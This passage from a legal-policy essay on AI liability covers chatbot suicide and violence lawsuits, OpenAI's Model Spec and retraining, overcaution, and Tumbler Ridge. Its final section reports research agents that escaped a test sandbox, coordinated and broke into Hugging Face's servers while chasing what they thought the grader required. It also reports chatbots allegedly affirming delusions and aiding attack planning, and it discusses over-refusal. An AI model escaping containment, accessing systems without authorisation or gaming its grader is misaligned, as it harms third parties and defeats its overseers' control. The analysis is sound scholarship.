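OpenAI was working on these problems before the Raines sued. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, published on 4 August 2025, it acknowledged that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. It introduced reminders to take a break during long sessions, and more than 90 physicians had helped it write scoring guides for long conversations. Earlier that year it had withdrawn an update that made the model too agreeable.

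On 26 August, the day the Raines filed their complaint, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) said that "recent heartbreaking cases" had led the company to describe its plans sooner than it had intended. OpenAI also admitted that its safeguards could weaken in long exchanges. ChatGPT might point to a suicide hotline when a user first mentioned intent, but many messages later give an answer that broke its rules. The Raines allege much the same about their son's conversations.

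A week later, OpenAI promised parental controls within a month and set out a 120-day plan in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025). By late September the company was testing a router that sent individual emotional messages to a more careful model, according to a statement by the head of ChatGPT reproduced in Willison (2025). OpenAI released the parental controls on 29 September. According to its *Introducing parental controls* (2025), a parent can set quiet hours, turn off memory, and receive an alert if human reviewers see signs that the teenager is in acute distress.

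OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* date the retraining to 3 October and the revised Model Spec to 27 October. OpenAI added rules for users under 18 in December, began predicting users' ages in January 2026, withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February, and launched a separate version for teenagers in August.

Character.AI announced its largest change on 29 October 2025. According to Fortune (2025), it would end open-ended chats for under-18s by 25 November and, until then, limit these chats to two hours a day, lowering the limit over time. Minors could still make videos and stories with the characters. To enforce the ban, the company combined its own age-estimation model with outside identity checks, according to Neowin's *Character.AI to end open-ended chats for under-18s*.

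### The Model Spec as a written specification

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Model Spec and tests them against it. Each rule has a level of authority. Nobody can override a root rule, such as the ban on helping to build weapons of mass destruction. The lower levels contain rules that OpenAI, an outside developer or a user can change, and guidelines on matters such as tone, which the model may drop when the context implies it should. Many rules come with a sample request, a reply marked as compliant and another marked as a violation.

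The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) lists three goals, one of which is to protect the company from "legal and reputational harm". Legal staff comment on drafts, along with researchers, engineers and others, according to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026).

The October revision extended the section on self-harm to cover delusions and mania. In one example, a user who has not slept for two nights feels close to universal truths and asks for the cheapest flight to Iceland the next day. The compliant reply suggests resting and talking to a professional or a loved one. The reply marked as a violation cheerfully lists flights. A new root rule forbids the model from engaging in any relationship that undermines a user's desire for human company.

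Several later rules also address behaviour like that alleged in the lawsuits. When OpenAI published its December rules for teenagers, it listed requests to keep secrets about unsafe behaviour as a higher-risk area. The Raines allege that ChatGPT helped Adam keep such secrets. The Next Web's *OpenAI launches ChatGPT for Teens and will auto-enrol under-18s* reports that since August 2026 the model should also not call itself a friend to a teenager or suggest that it has feelings.

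OpenAI also kept rules that the plaintiffs attack. The Raines want ChatGPT to end conversations that turn to methods of suicide, but the October version instructs the model never to "change or quit the conversation" in discussions of mental health, and it marks a reply that declines to talk about suicidal feelings as a violation. The "Assume best intentions" section, which the Raines blame for the model's failure to act on Adam's messages, was still there in March 2026.

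OpenAI aims to write the Model Spec up to three months ahead of what its models do, and it gives several reasons why they fall short of it. Training may lag behind a revision, and no training covers every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answer for the wrong reason, and then behave differently in conversations unlike those in its training. This gap could matter in court because a plaintiff can quote a rule that OpenAI wrote and its model broke. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) describes the public set of tests that OpenAI now uses to measure the gap.

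### The October 2025 retraining

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) explains how the company trained ChatGPT to follow such rules. OpenAI first wrote detailed guides to good and bad replies in three kinds of conversation: those with signs of psychosis or mania, those about suicide or self-harm, and those in which a user seems emotionally reliant on the chatbot. More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors then helped, for example by writing ideal replies to difficult prompts and rating different models' replies. OpenAI used the guides to train the model and to score it.

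OpenAI measured the results in three ways. It estimated how often the new model's replies broke the guides in real use, compared with those of the 15 August version of GPT-5. Clinicians rated more than 1,800 replies in difficult conversations, comparing the new model with GPT-4o. An automated grader scored the old and new versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations in each area.

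| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide or self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of weekly users showing signs | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Fall in undesired replies in real use | 65% | 65% | about 80% |
| Fall in undesired replies compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Replies that followed the guides, by automated grading | 27% before, 92% after | 77% before, 91% after | 50% before, 97% after |

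Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reports that ChatGPT has more than 800 million users, so the 0.15 per cent who show signs of suicidal planning or intent in a week are about 1.2 million people.

The clinicians' ratings are the most persuasive results, and they show the smallest gains. Scores from an automated grader that follows OpenAI's own guides mainly show that the model has learned OpenAI's definition of a good reply. The clinicians could apply their own judgment, but they agreed with one another on only 71 to 77 per cent of replies. A jury would face the same disagreement, since each side could probably find a qualified expert to defend its view of a disputed reply. All three measures assess what the model wrote and do not show whether fewer users came to harm.

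OpenAI also built a set of long conversations, chosen because models were likely to fail in them, and estimated that its latest models remained reliable in over 95 per cent of them. This partly addresses the Raines' complaint that the company had tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single questions. Before the update, OpenAI's standard safety tests covered suicide and self-harm but not delusions or emotional reliance. The company added tests for both, and was running them before deployment by the time it released GPT-5.1 in November.

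OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) gives the newest figures, which come from harder tests. It reports on training the model to detect risk that builds up gradually. Safe replies in long conversations rose by 50 per cent in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 16 per cent in cases of harm to others. These are relative gains, so 50 per cent could mean a rise from 40 to 60 per cent of replies or from 60 to 90. The model can also connect warning signs from different days by drawing on short notes about earlier conversations, which the system uses only when it detects a serious risk. With these notes, GPT-5.5 Instant gave 39 per cent more safe replies in self-harm cases spread over several conversations.

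An older test of requests about self-harm leaves little room for improvement. The four models compared in OpenAI's April 2026 safety report on GPT-5.5 scored between 0.926 and 0.987 out of 1, and OpenAI considered GPT-5.5 about level with its predecessor overall. OpenAI therefore also tested GPT-5.5 Instant with simulated users who press the model over many turns. In September, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra handled dangerous requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol, including when only the context revealed the danger.

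### Whether the lawsuits caused the changes

OpenAI attributes the changes to its own mission. In February 2026, after a court had coordinated the California cases, OpenAI promised in *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) that improvements would continue "independent of any litigation". Any defendant would want to say this, but California law gives some protection to those that do make changes in response to a suit. Plaintiffs cannot use a later safety improvement to prove negligence, because defendants might otherwise hesitate to make one. In 1974, the state's supreme court declined to extend this protection to strict liability claims, which the Raines also bring.

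The dates don't show whether OpenAI would have acted without any fear of liability. It admitted GPT-4o's failings in August 2025, three weeks before the Raines sued, and says it had started building family features earlier that year, so their lawsuit did not start this work. But Garcia had sued Character Technologies in October 2024, and OpenAI had had months to read the allegations against its competitor.

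Pressures other than the lawsuits may also explain these changes. OpenAI consulted the attorneys general of California and Delaware about its parental controls while both were reviewing its corporate restructuring, and that review gave them more immediate power over the company than any jury had. The Star's *What we know about ChatGPT’s new parental controls* (2025) notes that the controls followed the Raines' suit, but they also followed the press coverage of Adam's death. Character.AI announced its ban about two weeks after California's governor signed SB 243. Bloomberg Government's *Character.AI to Ban Children From Talking to Its Chatbots* (2025) credits both lawmakers and lawsuits, while the company cited feedback from regulators, safety experts and parents.

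Commercial aims worked both for and against these changes. OpenAI began predicting ages as it prepared to allow adult content on ChatGPT, according to Reuters' *OpenAI introduces global age prediction feature on ChatGPT to identify minor accounts* (2026). It would therefore have had a reason to identify minors even if nobody had sued. But OpenAI had earlier pushed to make ChatGPT more empathetic and human-like, which The Decoder contrasts with the October retraining.

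The history of GPT-4o suggests that the threat of liability has limited influence when customers want to keep a model. OpenAI removed GPT-4o when it released GPT-5, then restored it because some paying users missed its warmth. It kept offering GPT-4o for more than five months after the Raines blamed the model for their son's death, although it routed sensitive messages to other models. OpenAI (2026) explained the final withdrawal by saying that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose GPT-4o each day and that newer models had gained the qualities they liked, and its explanation did not mention the suits.

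OpenAI had trained its models since early 2023, before any of these suits, to refuse to give instructions for self-harm, and the August version of GPT-5 scored 77 per cent in that area before the update. It scored 27 per cent on psychosis and mania and 50 per cent on emotional reliance, which became prominent in the press and in complaints during 2025. This pattern is consistent with outside pressure drawing attention to neglected problems, but it can't separate the effect of the lawsuits from that of the press coverage.

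Better evidence could show whether liability caused these changes. Internal records would show whether staff cited a lawsuit when they asked for a change, and plaintiffs may obtain such records through discovery, the exchange of evidence before trial. Researchers could also run the same test conversations before and after each lawsuit was filed, comparing developers that were sued with similar ones that were not. They could also compare harms that received similar press coverage but differed in whether anyone could sue over them. If the model improved mainly on the harms that people could sue over, liability would be the more likely cause. For now, the most likely explanation is that the lawsuits sped up work already under way at OpenAI and influenced which problems it addressed first.

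### Changing the model or the product around it

Many of the changes did not alter how the chat models tend to behave. Character.AI could bar minors from its chats without retraining a model. OpenAI uses a separate model to estimate whether an account belongs to someone under 18. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) lists the evidence this model uses, such as the hours when someone is active and how long the account has existed. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by taking a selfie. Break reminders, parental alerts and message routing also leave the chat models unchanged.

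A company can introduce such measures quickly and prove in court that it did so, but they tend to have obvious gaps. Parental controls apply only after a parent and a teenager link their accounts. Either can send the invitation, but a parent who doesn't know about the app won't, and a teenager who wants privacy has little reason to. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT, it left the model available to outside developers, whose users do not get ChatGPT's router or parental alerts.

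A disposition stays with the model in every product that uses it, including products the developer has never seen. It is also harder to verify, because it may hold in the tested conversations and fail in others. The two kinds of change can support each other. Predicting that a user is 15 is of little use unless the model has learned to treat a 15-year-old differently. OpenAI now publishes separate scores for this behavior, according to its *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026).

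Better age checks may also lead to looser rules for adults. In *Building towards age prediction* (2025), OpenAI put teenagers' safety ahead of their privacy and freedom, and it has since described age prediction as a way to "treat adults like adults". If juries are more sympathetic to the parents of a dead child than to an adult user, liability gives developers more reason to protect minors than adults.

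### Overcaution and defensive medicine

Liability gives developers a reason to make their models refuse too much. Someone who takes a dangerous dose on a chatbot's advice may be able to sue, but someone who asks a chatbot for the safe dose and is refused has almost no chance of doing so, because negligence law rarely holds anyone liable for failing to offer help.

Because real emergencies are rare, even an accurate detector can raise more false alarms than correct ones. Suppose that a detector catches 90 per cent of users who show suicidal intent and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. Among a million users, OpenAI's estimate of 0.15 per cent implies 1,500 at risk. The detector would find 1,350 of them and also flag 9,985 others, more than seven for each correct flag. If the model ends the conversation whenever a user is flagged, most of the people it turns away will have been in no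 danger. Gently asking how they are feeling would do them much less harm.

The Model Spec treats evasion as a failure too. If a user gets dizzy on standing up, the model should explain the likely mechanism and common causes, and say when to see a doctor. A flat diagnosis would violate the spec, as would answering a question about buying a stock by saying only that the model isn't licensed to give financial advice. In practice OpenAI's models have been more cautious than the spec requires. In January 2026 the company acknowledged "unnecessary refusals and overly cautious or preachy responses", and in March it released an update that cut needless caveats.

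*OR-Bench* (Cui et al., 2024) measured how often 32 models refused harmless requests that sound dangerous. Models that refused more harmful requests generally refused more of the harmless ones too. This trade-off has since become less rigid. OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra answered unsafe requests more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol and also refused fewer harmless ones. In ordinary conversations, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between replies with and without its notes about earlier warning signs. That test would reveal little about people who ask about overdoses for good reasons, such as nurses and worried parents.

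Economists have studied the same incentive in medicine, where doctors may order tests mainly to protect themselves from lawsuits. *Defensive Medicine* (Frakes and Gruber, 2019) examined American military hospitals, where active-duty patients could not sue for negligent treatment but their family members could. Any patient at a civilian hospital could also sue. Because patients partly choose where to go, the study also used closures of military hospitals, which moved people into civilian care for reasons unrelated to their health. Immunity from suits reduced spending on hospital stays by about 5 per cent, with no measurable harm to patients.

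This suggests that liability produces some caution that protects nobody. But the comparison with chatbots is imperfect, because defensive doctors do more, ordering extra tests that someone else usually pays for, while a defensive chatbot does less. Doctors also had training, licences and long-established standards even without the threat of a suit, so a model that handled only 27 per cent of difficult conversations about psychosis or mania as its developer wanted had much more room to improve.

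Liability can also drive a supplier out of a market. Around 1990, after a manufacturer of jaw implants went bankrupt, patients whose implants had failed sued DuPont, which had supplied a polymer used in them. DuPont and other large suppliers then stopped selling materials for permanent implants. Galasso and Luo (2022), in *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?*, compared patents for implants with patents for other medical devices before and after these suits. Implant patents fell by about a third relative to the others, while patenting of the polymers did not measurably change. A developer whose model runs inside a small company's counselling app is in a similar position to DuPont. It earns little from the app and has far more money than the small company for plaintiffs to pursue, so it may forbid such uses.

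Character.AI's ban on minors was a withdrawal of this kind, and it ended both the danger of the chats and any comfort they gave lonely teenagers. But liability can also create demand for safer technology. In an earlier study, *Tort Reform and Innovation* (2017), Galasso and Luo found that when American states limited the liability of doctors and hospitals, inventors patented fewer medical devices, especially in fields where malpractice claims are common. Apparently, doctors who might be sued are willing to pay for devices that make mistakes less likely. OpenAI's retraining is closer to this demand for safer technology than to a withdrawal, because ChatGPT is its main product and the company could not leave the market as DuPont did.

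## The suits over violence by chatbot users against others

Megan Garcia and the Raines lost children who had used the chatbots themselves. In newer suits, a user attacked someone who had no part in the conversation. OpenAI cannot argue that these victims misused ChatGPT or broke its terms of use. But their families have to explain why a company must protect a stranger from a crime that a customer chose to commit, and American courts have long been reluctant to impose such a duty.

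### The killing of Suzanne Adams

In August 2025 Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at the home they shared in Greenwich, Connecticut. He had talked to GPT-4o for hundreds of hours over several months. According to Courthouse News' *Bank sues OpenAI over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT conversations*, First County Bank, the executor of Adams's estate, sued OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft in a San Francisco state court that December. The bank alleges that ChatGPT accepted all the delusions Soelberg offered and built them into a world of conspiracies against him. Its case is now part of the coordinated California proceeding.

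Soelberg's own estate sued separately in federal court. Its administrator, Emily Lyons, alleges that ChatGPT told him he was not crazy, that he had computer chips in his brain and that people he knew were trying to assassinate him. She says it eventually convinced him that his mother was trying to kill him. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the two estates bring the same kinds of claim, but that the bank's suit centres on the killing and Lyons's on the suicide.

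OpenAI asked the federal court to dismiss or pause Lyons's case because the state case covered the same ground. Judge Richard Seeborg refused on 13 April 2026. He decided only that both cases could proceed, not whether OpenAI owed a duty in either. According to Courthouse News' *OpenAI can't duck federal claims over murder-suicide tied to ChatGPT*, he noted that a failure-to-warn claim depends on what risk the defendant knew or should have known about, and that violence towards oneself and violence towards others "may not be the same risk".

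A jury could therefore find that OpenAI should have foreseen suicides but not killings. The company's own tests may become evidence on that question. Its October 2025 retraining covered psychosis, suicide and emotional reliance, with no separate category for violence. By May 2026 OpenAI was also measuring harm to others, so from then on it would have more difficulty claiming that it had not thought of the danger.

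### The shootings at Florida State University and Tumbler Ridge

A gunman killed two people at Florida State University in April 2025. Vandana Joshi, the widow of one of them, sued OpenAI in federal court in May 2026. State authorities had disclosed that ChatGPT gave the shooter information about guns and ammunition, and about when and where he would find the most people (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*). Joshi's suit also alleges that ChatGPT discussed mass shootings with him and never flagged the conversations to anyone (Claims Journal, 2026).

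Reason's *Don't Blame ChatGPT for the Florida State Shooting* (2026) objects that ChatGPT seems to have given neutral answers to questions that were not obviously murderous. That is fair for some of the questions on their own, since many students want to know when the student union is busy. But the same question means something else from a user who has been asking about mass shootings, so much depends on how close together the messages were and whether the system could connect them.

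OpenAI moved to dismiss the case in September 2026. It argued that it could not have known about the gunman's plan and had no duty to warn anyone, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Joshi replied in October that the First Amendment does not protect the company's conduct.

OpenAI knew much more in the Canadian case. In June 2025 its monitoring system flagged the account of Jesse Van Rootselaar, who lived in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, for "gun violence activity and planning" (quoted in Michigan Public, 2026). Plaintiffs say that two employees who reviewed the account thought she posed a credible threat and recommended contacting the Canadian authorities. OpenAI concluded that the threat fell below its threshold for doing so, closed the account and told nobody. She opened another account, and in February 2026 she killed eight people, six of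 them at the local secondary school, and then herself.

*OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports that 41 suits over the shooting were before a federal judge in California by November. The plaintiffs include survivors, victims' families, the school district and the province. *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits* (Weichel, 2026) reports that OpenAI first argued that the cases belong in British Columbia, where the witnesses and records are. The families answered that nearly everyone who reviewed the account worked in California, and that under the province's wrongful death rules some of them might recover little more than funeral costs. Damages that low would give a developer little financial reason to prevent a child's death.

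On 18 November OpenAI asked the judge to dismiss all 41 suits, citing the First Amendment and arguing that it had no duty to warn the police. In December the judge ordered OpenAI to release Van Rootselaar's conversations with most redactions removed. According to The News International's *OpenAI ordered to disclose Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT records in California lawsuits* (2026), the judge considered it a central issue that ChatGPT had been talking to someone who identified herself as a minor with mental health difficulties and allegedly asked for violent content.

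Other suits combine these patterns. One alleges that ChatGPT fed a North Carolina woman's delusions about her husband and then gave her a "personalized plan" for murdering him, according to Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot*. Another alleges that Google's Gemini chatbot encouraged a user to commit a mass shooting and then suicide, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Suicide Cases Echo Opioid Litigation Path* (2026). In San Francisco, a woman who says ChatGPT fuelled her stalker's delusions asked a court in April 2026 to make OpenAI cut off his access and ensure he had no new accounts.

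### When the law requires someone to control another person

Under American law, people generally have no duty to control a third person's conduct or to warn those whom that person might hurt. A bar customer who overhears a stranger planning a murder and tells no one isn't liable to the victim's family. The main exception is for someone who has a special relationship with either the dangerous person or the victim.

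The best-known example is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California*. In 1969 Prosenjit Poddar told a psychologist at a university hospital in Berkeley that he intended to kill a young woman, whom the psychologist could easily have identified as Tatiana Tarasoff. Campus police detained him briefly at the psychologist's request and let him go because he seemed rational. Nobody warned Tarasoff, and two months later he killed her. In 1976 the California Supreme Court held that a therapist who concludes, or by professional standards should conclude, that a patient is a serious danger to someone must take reasonable care to protect that person, for example by warning them or telling the police.

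Mark Stacey, whose wife died at Tumbler Ridge, argues that OpenAI had a similar responsibility because ChatGPT acted like a therapist for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI replies that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. That reply is stronger against California's later statute on therapists, which is about licensed professionals, than against *Tarasoff*, which rested on the relationship, not the licence. Courts can recognise new special relationships, as the California Supreme Court did in 2018 for universities and their students.

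The limits on whom the duty protects may be a bigger problem for Stacey. In 1980 the same court rejected a claim against a county that had released a young offender who threatened to kill a child in his neighbourhood and then killed one. He had not named a particular child, so the county had no specific person to warn. If Van Rootselaar never mentioned the school or anyone in it, OpenAI can make the same argument, although it could still have reported her to the police. Joshi has a different problem in Florida, where a state appeals court declined to adopt *Tarasoff* in 1991.

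Plaintiffs can avoid that question by arguing that OpenAI made the danger worse. The general rule that people have no duty to control others protects those who merely fail to help. Someone whose own conduct creates a risk owes ordinary care to anyone it foreseeably endangers. In *Weirum v. RKO General* (1975), a Los Angeles radio station had offered prizes to the first listeners to reach its travelling disc jockey. Two teenagers racing each other to find the disc jockey forced another driver off the road, killing him. The California Supreme Court upheld the verdict against the station without requiring a special relationship. First County Bank's claim that ChatGPT built up Soelberg's delusions fits this reasoning well. So does Joshi's claim that ChatGPT helped with planning, if the conversations support it.

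But this approach invites the free-speech defence. OpenAI argues that conversations with chatbots deserve the same protection as books and video games. Courts have usually refused to hold publishers and broadcasters liable when somebody imitated a crime from their work. A federal appeals court made an exception in 1997 for *Hit Man*, a murder manual that a contract killer had followed, but its publisher had conceded for the purposes of the case that it intended to help murderers, which no AI developer will do. A plaintiff would do better to argue that a chatbot, unlike a book, writes its answer for one person, who may just have described what he wants to do.

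Unlike a claim over what the chatbot said, a claim that OpenAI failed to tell the police about a flagged account requires the plaintiff to show a special relationship. But free speech is a weak defence to it, because telling the police does not require OpenAI to change anything its chatbot says. This may be why the Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs plead so many claims, including negligence, product liability and aiding and abetting.

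### Crimes as intervening causes

Even where a duty exists, the defendant can argue that the crime was an intervening cause, a later event that breaks the legal link between the careless act and the harm. Courts once treated a deliberate crime as almost always breaking that link. Under the modern rule, it does not if the likelihood of such a crime is what made the conduct careless. For example, a landlord who leaves a lobby door's lock broken in a building with a history of break-ins cannot avoid liability for a burglary by arguing that the burglar caused the harm.

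In the gun cases, courts disagreed about applying this to products. In *Hamilton v. Beretta* (2001), New York's highest court held that handgun makers owed no duty to people shot with illegally obtained guns, because the makers were too remote from the shooters. In 2003 a federal appeals court applying California law let shooting victims sue Glock for allegedly supplying more guns than the legal market could absorb, knowing that the surplus would reach criminals. Two years later, Congress ended most such suits with a statute that protects the gun industry. No such statute protects AI developers, so a court may look to either line of cases.

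A gun maker sells to a distributor and normally never learns who ends up with the weapon. OpenAI's system, however, takes part in every conversation and can stop helping at any point, so the company is closer to a shop assistant whose customer describes a planned shooting while buying the gun. Even the 2005 statute allows suits against a seller who supplies a gun to someone the seller knows, or should know, is likely to misuse it. The comparison with a gun maker works better for the developer of an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. That developer can't see conversations or close accounts, so it controls only the safeguards it builds in before release.

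A successful plaintiff may also collect only part of the damages from the developer, because the criminal shares the fault. In California a careless defendant pays for non-financial losses, such as the loss of a wife's companionship, only in proportion to its share of the fault. If a jury valued those losses at $10 million and put 80 per cent of the fault on the gunman and the rest on the developer, the developer would owe $2 million. Florida's supreme court ruled in 1997 that a careless defendant cannot reduce its share by blaming a deliberate criminal, so a developer there could owe the full $10 million.

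### What the plaintiffs would have developers do

A win for First County Bank would give developers more reason to train models to challenge delusions about other people. OpenAI already trains ChatGPT not to affirm them, but going further is difficult. eWEEK's *OpenAI Sued Over Claims ChatGPT Fueled Stalking Delusions* reports that researchers have warned that directly contradicting deluded users can make them withdraw. A model could express doubt gently and suggest involving someone the user trusts. But if a user believes his mother is poisoning him, the standard advice to talk to family could put her in danger. A developer would need training examples in which the model notices whom the user fears and directs him to a clinician or an emergency service instead.

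Joshi's suit would push developers to make models refuse help with planning violence, including when the user spreads the plan over several innocent-looking questions. Martin reports that Joshi also argues ChatGPT should have alerted someone that the police might need to investigate. A separate classifier can do this instead of the chat model, by scanning conversations and sending suspicious ones to human reviewers, which is roughly how OpenAI found Van Rootselaar.

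The Tumbler Ridge suits concern what should happen next. The family of Maya Gebala, a 12-year-old whom the shooter severely wounded, alleges that OpenAI's ban was almost meaningless because the company's help page told people with deactivated accounts how to register again with another email address (Mother Jones, *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting*, 2026). OpenAI has since promised to get better at catching banned users who return and to improve how it refers threats to the police. Neither change requires retraining a chat model, and a court ruling that OpenAI had a duty to warn would mostly regulate the work of its investigations staff.

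### Privacy and false alarms

Lior (2026), in *Tarasoff Meets the AI Age*, argues that a duty to protect or warn would bring some clarity to the law on AI liability. According to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, sees Tumbler Ridge as a sign of what goes wrong when companies regulate themselves instead of having to report violent threats. The strongest objections to such a duty concern accuracy and scale. Fortune (2026) points out that even trained clinicians are bad at predicting violence, and that a therapist sees dozens of patients while an AI platform has hundreds of millions of users.

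Suppose a chatbot has a billion weekly users and one in a million of them, or 1,000 people, is planning a serious attack. A detector that catches 90 per cent of the planners and wrongly flags only 0.1 per cent of everyone else would flag 900 planners and about a million innocent people. If human reviewers then cleared 99 per cent of the false alarms and kept every real one, the police would still receive about 10,000 mistaken reports a week, or about 11 for each correct one. Some of the people wrongly reported would be novelists, and others would be people who had frightening thoughts they did not intend to act on and had confided in a chatbot because they were afraid to tell a person.

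A dissenting judge in *Tarasoff* made the related argument that patients who feared exposure would avoid treatment and that violence might increase as a result. Users could likewise move to a chatbot whose maker doesn't monitor conversations. A federal statute on stored communications already lets the providers it covers tell the authorities about an emergency that threatens someone's life. Requiring disclosure is a bigger step, because a company that is liable only for missing threats will report too often.

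These figures are a reason not to require companies to report every flag, but they are a weaker defense for OpenAI in the Tumbler Ridge case. If the plaintiffs are right, OpenAI's human reviewers had already filtered the flags and recommended calling the authorities. A court could limit the duty to such cases, where the company actually believes a threat is serious.

However, that narrower duty could leave companies worse off for monitoring their users. OpenAI's defence in the Florida case is that it did not know, and it is in more trouble over Tumbler Ridge because it had looked. Fortune warns that companies might monitor less for this reason. Courts could counter this by asking what a reasonable developer *would have* detected, but they would again have to decide how much surveillance of private conversations is reasonable.

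### From shootings to weapons of mass destruction

A model that helped somebody build a biological weapon would raise the same issues on a larger scale. The victims would be strangers to the developer, and somebody else's crime would be the direct cause of their injuries. *Tarasoff* probably wouldn't help the victims much, since the attacker might have no particular victim in mind. They would have a better chance arguing that the model's assistance itself created the danger.

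The closest precedent, the 1998 fertiliser ruling over the Oklahoma City bombing, is discouraging for the plaintiffs. The court dismissed the product claim and also rejected negligence, holding that the bombing was an unforeseeable intervening crime. It reasoned partly that such a bomb was so hard to make that only a few people could have done it. That reasoning would be much weaker for an AI model that is dangerous because it enables more people to make one.

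Developers also test for that danger and publish what they find. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it added safeguards because it could not rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. A developer that has published such a warning can hardly call the misuse unforeseeable, whereas a fertiliser company could say that it had never seriously considered terrorists. The developer can, however, use the same document to show that it took precautions.

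Plaintiffs would still have difficulty proving causation. The developer would say that the attacker could have found the same instructions in a library, and the plaintiffs would need records of his conversations with the chatbot to show which steps he could not have completed alone. In the Tumbler Ridge litigation, OpenAI had kept such records and a judge could order their release. If an attacker had run a downloaded model on his own computer, the developer would have no records to hand over.

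## Harm done by AI agents that nobody instructed

In July 2026, several OpenAI models broke into the servers of another company, Hugging Face, although nobody had told them to. They were running as agents, which carry out long tasks on computers by themselves. The attack involved no human criminal whom the victim could blame, as the families could in the suits over shootings. That leaves only the models, which cannot be sued, and the developer, which never intended the attack.

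### The break-in at Hugging Face

The main attacker in the incident at Hugging Face, which hosts open-source AI models and data, was a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the company was testing how well its models could hack. The models had weaker safeguards than its public products and ran in an environment that was supposed to be cut off from the internet. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Agents stuck on those 198 tasks got out of the environment, pooled their efforts and looked for solutions on other companies' systems. They gained nothing by it, since most already had an answer that OpenAI's grader would have accepted, but they kept going because they expected the grader to check more than it did.

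In late May, an OpenAI team noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. The leaders who handled a related outage in early July did not realise how significant this was, and the tests resumed after repairs. By 8 July agents were online again. Fortune (2026) says they entered Hugging Face's servers on 9 July, while OpenAI's timeline says they first ran code there on 11 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July. On 19 July an alert at OpenAI led its staff to the agents, and on 21 July the company admitted responsibility. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in November, alleges instead that OpenAI learned it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack.

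The agents ran code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers, took full control of one, and obtained some private data and credentials for the company's messaging platform. Agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI does offer to the public, also copied private test data into a public dataset. Dubach reports in *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* that Hugging Face found no tampering with the software it distributes and no bulk copying of databases, but notes that these findings cover only the systems and logs the company examined. The agents also gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters. OpenAI says that none of its customers' data was affected.

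Hugging Face's losses are therefore probably mostly staff time and the cost of checking and securing its systems. Nobody appears to have sued for damages over the break-in.

Anthropic disclosed soon afterwards that its models had entered the production systems of three organisations during similar tests (Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish, 2026, *AI Gone Rogue*). The California Attorney General alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Yet KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the state's law on frontier AI did not require OpenAI to report the July attack.

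### Suits for court orders and penalties

Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST), a New York nonprofit, filed the first suit on 29 September. Lotz (2026) quotes its main argument in *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*: "OpenAI is responsible for the conduct of its agents." LASST alleges a breach of California's anti-hacking statute and sues under the Unfair Competition Law, which the Raines also used. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* that LASST wants the court to forbid OpenAI and its agents from accessing computer systems without authorisation. LASST does not seek damages, and Hugging Face is not a party. OpenAI calls the suit "completely without merit".

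LASST has to show that it lost money or property itself, and says it diverted staff and funds to deal with the hack. California's supreme court accepted a similar argument from a doctors' association in 2023, which makes this one more plausible. If LASST won, OpenAI would have a one-sentence rule for its agents, more specific than any negligence verdict, and a judge could punish the company for wilfully disobeying that rule.

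Iowa's attorney general sent OpenAI a multistate letter about the incident on 4 August (Iowa Attorney General, 2026). All eight states that sued in October cite rogue agents among OpenAI's faults, but only Iowa's separate count, which Bernard and Hendrix mention, is about testing such agents. That count concerns what the company does with a model before any customer has seen it, while most of the suits against OpenAI concern what ChatGPT said to customers.

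The broadest suit came on 12 November, when four nonprofits, including Public Citizen, sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX in San Francisco. A LASST lawyer was among their counsel. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* argues that the companies know they can't reliably control their models but keep making them more capable. It cites the Hugging Face incident and others, including access to an Australian government health database and a false report to the Philadelphia police. According to Hetzscholdt (2026), in *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, the plaintiffs want to halt the development of advanced AI. Hetzscholdt finds the evidence of models evading controls credible but the claims about existential threats speculative.

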